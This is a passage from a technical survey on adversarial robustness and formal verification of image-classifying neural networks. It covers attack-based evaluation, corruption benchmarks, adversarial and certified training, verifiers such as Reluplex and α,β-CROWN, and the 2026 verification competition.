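A one-step attack changes all the pixels in an image together. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist such changes, and it classified 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1 per cent under the one-step attack, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under twenty. Anyone who tested it with only the one-step attack would have overestimated its robustness by at least ten percentage points.

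### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that the network is not locally robust at that image, because it produces a counterexample that anyone can check. If the attack fails, a different search might still find one. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the share of images for which the network is both right and locally robust, and a better attack can lower it.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were all very similar. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but allowed that isolated worse points might exist. This evidence applies only to networks whose gradients guide an attack towards higher loss, and many defences worked by making the gradients useless to an attacker.

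If a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the network, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same. The gradient is then zero and PGD has no direction to follow, although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got round such defences by running the rounding step normally but calculating the gradient as if it were absent. When a defence altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Of nine defences they examined from a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on obscured gradients, and six of these kept less than 10 per cent accuracy under the new attacks. Adversarial training, which did not rely on this effect, kept 47 per cent.

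Similar failures came before and after. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner had already shown that attackers could evade ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke thirteen more defences. By this time developers knew that they should try adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. The developers of these thirteen had tried them, but not hard enough.

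Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs that an attack may be failing because the defence hides its gradients, rather than because the network is robust. A result is suspect if a one-step attack does better than a many-step one, if an attacker without the weights does better than one who has them, or if random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. Larger changes to the images should also fool the network more often, and unlimited changes should fool it every time, since the attacker could turn every picture plain grey. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can pass all five checks and still be hiding its gradients.

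Gradients can also vanish by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks that read marks on ballot papers and were often so confident that limited numerical precision turned their gradients into zeros. The networks looked robust to standard attacks until a modified loss function restored the gradients. Not all defences fail under adaptive attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One lost its apparent robustness, while two that produced more realistic images lost only a little accuracy.

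Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests this by having language models try to break published image defences without human help. It described the task as hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025, and models have become much more capable since.

### Scores under attack

Comparing networks requires testing them all with the same attack, even if it is not always the strongest one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and one of the others, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. An image counts toward a network's score only if all four attacks fail on it.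 When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended networks, many published scores were over ten points too high, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers also welcome adaptive attacks, in case developers tune their defences to AutoAttack. The main list uses CIFAR-10 and lets attacks change each pixel value by up to 8/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all ordinary networks fall below 10 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack.

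Networks trained to resist attack do much better, but progress has slowed. The best CIFAR-10 score rose from 44 per cent, for the network of Mądry and colleagues, to 71 per cent six years later, according to Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. In July 2026 the top network scored 75.28 per cent under attack and 93.6 on clean images, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the top network scored 62.12 per cent under attack, with an allowed change of 4/255, and 78.80 on clean images. Both networks date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard.

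Some of the remaining errors on attacked images may be impossible to eliminate. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They estimated that the original label no longer fits about a tenth of attacked images, so a network that still gives that label for those images is arguably wrong.

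### Noise, fog and unfamiliar pictures

A network may fail on the worst image within a tiny distance of the original and still cope well with ordinary bad weather, as the stop-sign classifier did at dusk. A second family of benchmarks therefore tests every network on images altered in the same ways, using changes such as fog that are not designed to fool it, and reports the average accuracy.

The best-known corruption test is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it has 19 types of corruption, such as noise, frost and fog, each at five levels of severity. *SwordBench* leaves out the highest level because it often hides the object completely. Corruption tests can therefore also produce pictures that no longer fit their labels.

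The usual summary score compares a network with a reference network. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) gives the formula for one type of corruption c:

CE(c) = (sum of the network's error rates over all severities) ÷ (the same sum for the reference)

Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 10, 15, 20, 30 and 45 per cent, which add up to 120, and the reference network's add up to 240. The network then scores 50 per cent for fog, and a lower score is better. The mean corruption error is the average of these scores over all the corruption types.

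This score includes mistakes that the network would make on clean images, so a more accurate network gets a better score even if fog harms it just as much. *VLM-RobustBench* applied the formula to models that answer questions about pictures. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-30B scored between 56 and 71 per cent, depending on the category of corruption. On a harder set, every model scored between 85 and 102 per cent. The reference model answered only 31.2 per cent of the clean questions in that set correctly, so corruptions could not lower its accuracy much.

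ImageNet-C may now be too easy. *LAION-C* (2025) found that current vision models average close to 60 per cent accuracy on it or higher, but do much worse on a new set of distortions. One likely reason is that developers now train models on huge collections of web pictures, where fog and blur are common. The DINOv3 model was the most robust to ImageNet-C's corruptions among those compared in *DINOv3* (2025). However, in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, including compression and changes in brightness. They found that the models were generally not robust to these edits, which also made classifiers built on them less accurate.

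A third kind of test uses pictures unlike the ones the classifier was trained on. ImageNet-R contains stylised versions of familiar ImageNet classes, another set contains sketches, and ObjectNet contains examples that its makers chose to be difficult. *DINOv3* reports results on these sets for a simple classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, using features from the DINOv3 network. Compared with the previous version, DINOv2, scores rose by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on sketches and 13 on ObjectNet. These are large gains, and they came without training against an attacker.

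### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most widely used way to make a network resist attack. Mądry and colleagues write its goal as

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the image. The inner maximum represents an attacker choosing δ to raise the loss, and the outer minimum represents the developer choosing θ to lower it. In practice, the developer holds the weights fixed while running PGD on a batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats both steps on the next batch.

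Early adversarial training used the one-step attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce a network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on two kinds of random noise of the same size was almost useless, with error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 per cent, because noise rarely shifts an image in a direction that causes errors. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended the method to ImageNet and found that some networks did better on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack uses the correct label to decide how to change the pixels, so the change can reveal the label. Mądry and colleagues found that when the allowed change was large, networks trained on one-step attacks had no resistance to PGD.

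Training against PGD worked better but needed larger networks, because small ones put every image in the same class. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that the usual ten attack steps also make each round of training take nine times as much computation. Their best network reached 74 per cent on CIFAR-10 after training on 300 million synthetic images. Extrapolating from smaller runs, they predict that the score will level off near 90 per cent, and that matching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That forecast assumes existing methods, so a better one could overturn it. The approach has spread to other systems. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses it in both training stages of a model that handles pictures and text.

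If developers could compute the inner maximum exactly, a low loss would guarantee that no permitted change makes the network misclassify a training image. PGD finds a harmful change, but not necessarily the worst one. Adversarial training therefore does not by itself prove that a network is robust, and developers who want a guarantee use other training methods that make proofs easier.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

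Networks that resist attack usually make more mistakes on clean images. Bunzel measured this for 184 robust networks on four RobustBench lists, comparing each with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points, on CIFAR-10 with a weaker attack, to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On ImageNet, where every robust network had an exact match, it was 8.5 points. The ordinary ImageNet networks were trained with an older recipe, so the true loss may be larger.

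Researchers disagree about whether robust training must reduce accuracy. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues that finds the loss inherent. Suppose, for illustration, that an animal's outline identifies it 95 per cent of the time, and that a faint texture, which an attacker can reverse, raises this to 99. A network that ignores the texture loses four percentage points of accuracy, however well its developers train it. But if the outline alone were always enough, ignoring the texture would not reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe one set of artificial data where robust training rules out the most accurate classifier, and another where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but only robust training finds it. The theory therefore can't settle the question for real photographs.

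Experiments suggest that at least part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the adversarial training methods used. Compared with standard adversarial training, *Generalist++* (2025) raised an ImageNet network's clean accuracy from 64.02 to 65.48 per cent and its accuracy under attack by 0.92 points. *RobustART* (2021) trained networks against changes of only 0.5/255, which improved the clean accuracy of transformers, a newer type of network, but reduced that of convolutional networks. However, training against such small changes provides little protection.

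Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. If so, the images' visible features contain enough information to do much better than today's best network. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the attacker designed the images to fool a network, but it is still hard to see why a network should have to stop at 75 per cent. Anyone choosing a network today has to accept the loss of accuracy, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable for photographs.

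### Whether robustness carries over

Resistance to one kind of change is weak evidence of resistance to another. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against attacks with a cap on the change to each pixel (L∞) gives only limited protection against attacks capped by a different measure of distance. Even under the same measure, Mądry and colleagues' digit-reading network failed abruptly when the changes were slightly larger than those used in training. *Auto-ART* describes a larger test, MultiRobustBench, which ran nine attacks at 20 strengths against 16 defended networks. When a network had to withstand all of them, its accuracy was worse than random guessing.

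Robustness to corruption does not imply robustness to attack, so a developer who needs both has to test for both. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that several networks trained without labels cope better with corrupted images than conventional networks do. But one of them, DINO, an ancestor of DINOv3, was no harder to attack than conventional networks.

A network that resists attack does not necessarily classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the most robust ImageNet networks in pairs. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which the two networks in a pair confidently gave different labels, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The networks matched a person's choice between 48.6 and 51.3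 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while the majority choice of other people matched it about 86 per cent of the time.

The coin-toss result is limited evidence against the networks, because when two networks give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with any given person, and the average over the pair has to be 50 per cent. The figures do show that none of the four networks consistently agreed with people when a pair disagreed. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

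## Proving that a neural network keeps a property

An attack examines only some of the permitted inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, states the task in a general form. An engineer supplies a network f, a condition on its inputs (the precondition) and a condition on its outputs (the postcondition). A program called a verifier then has to show that

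for every x that meets the precondition, f(x) meets the postcondition

or else produce a counterexample, meaning an x that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition.

For local robustness, the precondition might be that every pixel of the input is within ε of the corresponding pixel in a given photograph, and the postcondition might be that "stop sign" scores higher than every other label. Preconditions and postconditions can also express quite different requirements, such as that a flight controller never orders a turn when the nearest aircraft is far away.

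Some networks are small enough to verify by hand. This one has a single input x, two ReLU units and a single output y:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + 0.5

Suppose we want to prove that y is positive for every x from −1 to 2. Each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input unchanged. If x is below 0, both units are off and y = 0.5. If x is between 0 and 1, only the first is on and y = x + 0.5. If x is above 1, both are on and y = x − (x − 1) + 0.5 = 1.5. So y is never below 0.5, and the property is true.

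A 2023 ISO/IEC standard lists three possible results of such an analysis: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. A verifier could achieve soundness alone by always returning "inconclusive", or completeness alone by always returning "proved", but it would be useless either way. Many verifiers begin with an attack such as PGD, because a single counterexample is enough to disprove the property.

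### Why exact answers are expensive

Going through the cases works for two units, but each further unit doubles the number of on-off combinations. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which is a reason to doubt that any method can always avoid this growth. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them.

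Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since one only has to run it through the network. To show that finding one is hard, Katz and colleagues turned a famous puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause true. In the network, 1 stands for true, 0 for false, and 1 − C for "not C". If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three parts of a clause, the network computes

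1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

When all three parts are 0, this gives 1 − 1 = 0. When at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. The network then adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly determine whether the output can reach n would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

The argument works only if every input is exactly or nearly 0 or 1, but a network also accepts values in between. Katz and colleagues describe extra units to enforce this restriction, but those units still allow an input of 0.5. An easy fix is to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero for every input x. Between 0 and 1, this holds only at x = 0 and x = 1.

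NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. Many practical questions are much easier because most units are either always on or always off over a limited range of inputs.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues applied their method to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table, but the table took up more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in under three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the one with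 the lowest score.

Engineers had tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Those tests can't rule out a fault between the tested points, because the inputs vary continuously.

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex can't handle the bend in a ReLU. Reluplex therefore treats the value entering each unit and the value leaving it as separate variables, which may disagree for a while. It searches for a counterexample in four steps:

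1. It finds values that satisfy the linear constraints.
2. It picks a unit whose two values do not match and corrects one of them, which may upset another constraint that it then has to repair.
3. If the same unit has needed five corrections, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
4. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

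During the search, Reluplex also narrows the range of each variable, and a unit whose input can no longer change sign needs no split. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest, so the program explored only a minute fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The method is sound and complete in theory, but the program used rounded arithmetic, which weakens the guarantee.

One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The proofs took about 110 hours in total. Reluplex also proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead.

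Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable, which means the property was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may continue to turn. A different counterexample, which took 11 hours to find, revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the designers planned to retrain the network.

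Katz and colleagues also proved local robustness at individual points. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by 0.01 and about 4 hours when it could change by 0.1, because a wider range leaves more units undecided. The team also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by running two copies of a network side by side, but this worked only for small networks.

ISO/IEC distinguish local properties, which concern the surroundings of one sample, from global ones, which hold for every possible input. Global properties are practical for a collision-avoidance system because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, and engineers can state their valid ranges. Nobody can write down the range of pixel values that makes up all photographs of stop signs, so researchers usually prove local robustness for one photograph at a time. A proof for one photograph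 doesn't cover others.

### Bounds, slopes and splits

Most later verifiers avoid going through cases for as long as possible. They instead estimate how far the output could move, using calculations that may give too high a figure but never too low a one. Kwiatkowska describes the usual approach, forward analysis, also called bound propagation, in which the verifier takes the permitted range of inputs, bounds the values in each layer in turn, and checks whether the bounds on the output satisfy the postcondition.

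The simplest form uses intervals. In the two-unit network, x lies between −1 and 2, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Likewise, x − 1 lies between −2 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The lowest output that these ranges allow is

0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5

The bound is correct, because y is never below −0.5, but it does not prove that y is positive. It is too low because intervals do not record that both units depend on the same x, so the calculation combines values that cannot occur together. ReLU(x) is 0 only when x is 0 or less, whereas ReLU(x − 1) is 1 only when x is 2.

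Linear bounds keep that information by replacing each bent function with straight lines above or below it. ReLU(x) is never below the line ax, for any slope a from 0 to 1. Over the permitted range, ReLU(x − 1) is never above (x + 1)/3, the line joining its values at the two ends. Together these give

y ≥ ax − (x + 1)/3 + 0.5 = (a − 1/3)x + 1/6

The usefulness of this bound depends on the slope:

| Slope a | y is at least | Lowest value for x from −1 to 2 |
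|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 − x/3 | −1/2, at x = 2 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6, everywhere |
| 1 | 1/6 + 2x/3 | −1/2, at x = −1 |

With a slope of 0 or 1, the result is no better than the one from intervals. With a slope of 1/3, the lowest value is 1/6, which is positive, so the property is proved. A program can find this slope by starting anywhere from 0 to 1 and making small adjustments that raise the lowest value. Raising the slope a by 0.01 raises the lowest value by 0.02 when a is below 1/3 and reduces it by 0.01 when a is above 1/3. Verifiers with optimised bounds adjust very many slopes together, using gradients as in training. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, so a poor choice can make the verifier fail to find a proof but can't make it accept a false one.

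Optimised bounds are still incomplete. The true minimum of y is 0.5, so the statement that y is always above 0.3 is true, but these lines can't prove it. The remedy is to split the problem into parts and bound each one separately. If the verifier splits the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, even intervals are enough:

- For x from −1 to 1, the second unit is off. ReLU(x) is at least 0, so y is at least 0 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.
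- For x from 1 to 2, ReLU(x) is at least 1 and ReLU(x − 1) is at most 1, so y is at least 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5.

Repeating this is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for each part, discards the parts where the bound proves the property, and splits the rest until no parts remain or it finds a counterexample. The method can be complete for ReLU networks because the network is linear in any part where every unit is fixed on or off. In the worst case, this again requires 2ⁿ parts for n units.

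The choice of split matters, because splitting at x = 0 would have left the interval bound at −0.5 for the part from 0 to 2. Linear bounds would still succeed there, because ReLU(x) equals x exactly and ReLU(x − 1) is at most x/2, so y is at least x/2 + 0.5. Better bounds therefore reduce the number of splits but take longer to compute, and much of the skill in building a verifier lies in balancing these two effects.

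Kwiatkowska also describes working backwards, from a condition on the output to the inputs that satisfy it. This helps when a property is false and an engineer wants to know how often it fails. In the two-unit network, y is above 1 exactly when x is above 0.5, which covers half of the range from −1 to 2. For larger networks the exact set is usually too hard to compute, so the verifier finds a smaller region where the property is guaranteed to hold and estimates what share of the inputs that region covers.

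### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results for thirteen tools. Each test, called an instance, consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tools ran on rented computers of equal cost. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gained nothing for an inconclusive result and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers grouped related instances into benchmarks and scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

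| Tool | Score | Instances solved, of 3,373 | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |

The penalty for wrong answers is severe enough to change the ranking. In one benchmark, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for solving 963 of the 1,080 instances but lost 12,900 for 86 wrong answers, so it scored zero.

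α,β-CROWN combines the methods used on the two-unit network. It propagates linear bounds, adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent (the α part), and carries the conditions created by each split into the bounds (the β part). It also won the previous year, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Only seven tools completed that round.

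The new runner-up, Vibecheck, is "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote it under human direction. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It solved 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers found no wrong answers. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh, though it ran without a graphics processor and entered only about half the benchmarks. Vibecheck relies largely on published techniques, and its developers describe only its branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". Its result is therefore stronger evidence that AI can build a competitive verifier quickly than that AI has found a better verification method.

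A much simpler entry without branch and bound helps to show how much the technique contributes. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline, runs a PGD attack, tries linear bounds with and without optimised slopes, and then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. On networks that classify malware, it solved 149 of 150 instances. On a set of CIFAR-100 photographs, it proved none, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The comparison exaggerates the effect of branch and bound, since SuperSimple skipped some benchmarks and its developer ran it without a graphics processor. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also excluded the images that plain linear bounds could handle.

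The winner solved 94 per cent of the instances, but engineers could not necessarily verify 94 per cent of the networks they use. Almost a third of the instances came from the benchmark of 1,080, which both leading tools solved completely. Without it, the winner's share falls to 91 per cent. The competing teams also voted on which benchmarks to include, and the α,β-CROWN team had proposed seven of the 24. Vibecheck scored higher than α,β-CROWN on two of those seven, so the benchmarks did not always favour the team that proposed them.

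### How large a network, and which property

The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million. The properties to be proved also differed, so a network's size is a poor guide to how hard the proof is.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 6 | The controlled drone is stable within a given region | 80 of 80 |
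| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Every state marked safe meets the safety limits, and the system never leaves the safe set | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The original ten properties | 186 of 186 |
| Predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Limited error, response in the right direction, output within a given range | 62 of 62 |
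| Cut-down vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

Results on the ACAS Xu benchmark show how far the field has advanced. In 2017, Reluplex ran out of time on several of the properties. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, although faster computers account for part of the improvement.

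VGGNet-16 has nearly two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed for it. One reason is that some of the changes affected only a single pixel, so many units could not change state. Splitting takes a lot of computation when the states of many units remain undetermined within the permitted range, and the number of such units depends on the range and the weights as well as the size of the network. The proofs cover only particular changes to particular photographs, so they do not establish that VGGNet-16 is robust in general.

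Transformers add another difficulty because they multiply values that both depend on the input and use smooth functions as well as ReLUs, so each operation needs its own bounds. The benchmark uses small transformers with two or three layers, three attention heads each, and a simpler replacement for one standard component. These networks classify only about 60 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The benchmark also leaves out most images that were easy to attack or verify. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, but so few known counterexamples remained that the benchmark could hardly reveal a wrong proof. Transformers in everyday use are far larger. One way to handle large networks without tracing bounds through them is randomised smoothing, which gives statistical guarantees for a classifier that averages its answers over random noise.

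Some properties describe changes that are more realistic than small changes to each pixel. In one benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks the generator and the classifier together. Both leading tools solved all 72 instances. This method can express changes that the usual measures of distance don't capture, but the proof covers only the slants that the generator can produce. Another benchmark, for indoor robots, covers camera movements. The leading tools solved 99 of its 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

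The benchmark of 1,080 instances uses sentences from two collections, one of questions about whether a chatbot is human and the other of medical queries. The sentences were reworded in ways meant to preserve their meaning, and a language model turned each version into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier had to show that a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the smallest box containing the lists for all versions of a sentence. This was false for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, however, and a proof covers a new rewording only if the language model places it inside the box.

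### Training networks that are easier to prove

Adversarial training often produces a network that is hard to attack but also hard to verify. Certified training instead includes the verifier's bounds in the quantity that training minimises. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, explain how. For each training image, the program propagates intervals through the network and finds a lower bound on the margin between the correct label's score and each other score. It then computes the loss as if the network had actually produced those margins. The true worst-case loss lies between two quantities the developer can calculate:

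loss under a PGD attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from intervals

If the interval loss is low enough, the network is provably robust at that image. Developers usually start with a small permitted change and increase it gradually, because training is otherwise unstable.

Intervals gave the weakest bounds on the two-unit network, yet the best current methods of certified training rely on them. Training can change the weights until intervals work well. Suppose the second unit in that network has an adjustable weight w:

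y = ReLU(x) − w × ReLU(x − 1) + 0.5

The interval bound is then 0.5 − w. At w = 1 it is −0.5, as before, and at w = 0.4 it is 0.1, which proves that y is positive. But lowering w also changes the output at x = 2 from 1.5 to 2.1. If 1.5 was the right answer, the change makes the proof easier but the network less accurate, even though the original network already had the property.

Newer methods try to reduce this cost by combining the two losses. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

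k × (interval loss) + (1 − k) × (loss under attack)

where k is a number between 0 and 1 chosen by the developer. Another, SABR, propagates intervals through a smaller box around a point found by PGD. The smaller box does not cover every permitted change, so its bounds are not sound during training. This does no harm to the final proof, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

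Ladner and colleagues report figures for six networks trained with MTL-IBP and checked with α,β-CROWN. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. Standard accuracy is accuracy on clean images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier has proved local robustness. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

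| Images and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
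| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A timeout counts against certified accuracy, although the network may well be robust at that image. The share of images that the first network classifies correctly and robustly lies between 66.04 per cent, if it is robust at none of the timed-out images, and 72.62 per cent, if it is robust at all of them. For the wide network, the range is 60.28 to 74.61 per cent. Because these ranges overlap, the wide network may be the more robust of the two, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

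The trade-off between accuracy and guarantees is clearest at a distance of 8/255. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench keeps about 75 per cent accuracy under attack, while the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49 per cent, with a standard accuracy of 57.19 per cent. The gap does not measure the effect of certified training alone, because the networks differ in other ways and the score under attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. A developer who wants proofs at this distance currently has to accept a classifier that gets more than four in ten ordinary images wrong.

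Part of the apparent progress in certified training comes from how researchers compare methods. Each method has settings that trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report only one combination of the two. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for the whole range of good combinations. They often found better ones than the original papers reported, and concluded that recent advances were smaller than researchers had assumed, especially for larger permitted input changes. No method was best throughout. SABR generally did better when standard accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

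Even networks trained to be provable can be too hard for current verifiers. Across the six networks in the table, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen selected 60 instances from these networks, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN did best, proving 27, finding counterexamples for 11, and leaving the other 22 undecided.

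## Why a proved system can still fail

When a verifier decides an instance in the network's favour, it has proved a conditional statement. Russell and colleagues give the general form of such a theorem for an AI system:

if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ

For a collision-avoidance network, the assumption φ might be that another aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed, and that the sensors measure both correctly. The requirement ψ might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict". A system with a correct proof of this kind can still cause harm, because φ is false where people use the system or because ψ leaves out something they want. The theorem can also be false for the system as it runs, since verifiers usually model the system with exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. The verifier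 may also have bugs.

### Outside the assumed range

Doyle's counterexample shows that a proved system can fail when φ is false. The controller was provably optimal for the modeled plant but could fail on one that differed very slightly.

MetaRoom, the benchmark of tiny camera movements for indoor robots, has a similarly narrow φ. Its networks sort small colour images into 20 classes of object. Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees as typical limits on the camera movement. A robot that drives at half a metre per second and takes 30 pictures a second moves about 17 millimetres between pictures, roughly 1,700 times the proved distance. A turn of one degree is 4,000 times the proved angle. Each proof covers a hundredth of a millimetre on either side of one camera position, so covering a metre of travel would take 50,000 proofs, even if the camera always pointed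 the same way.

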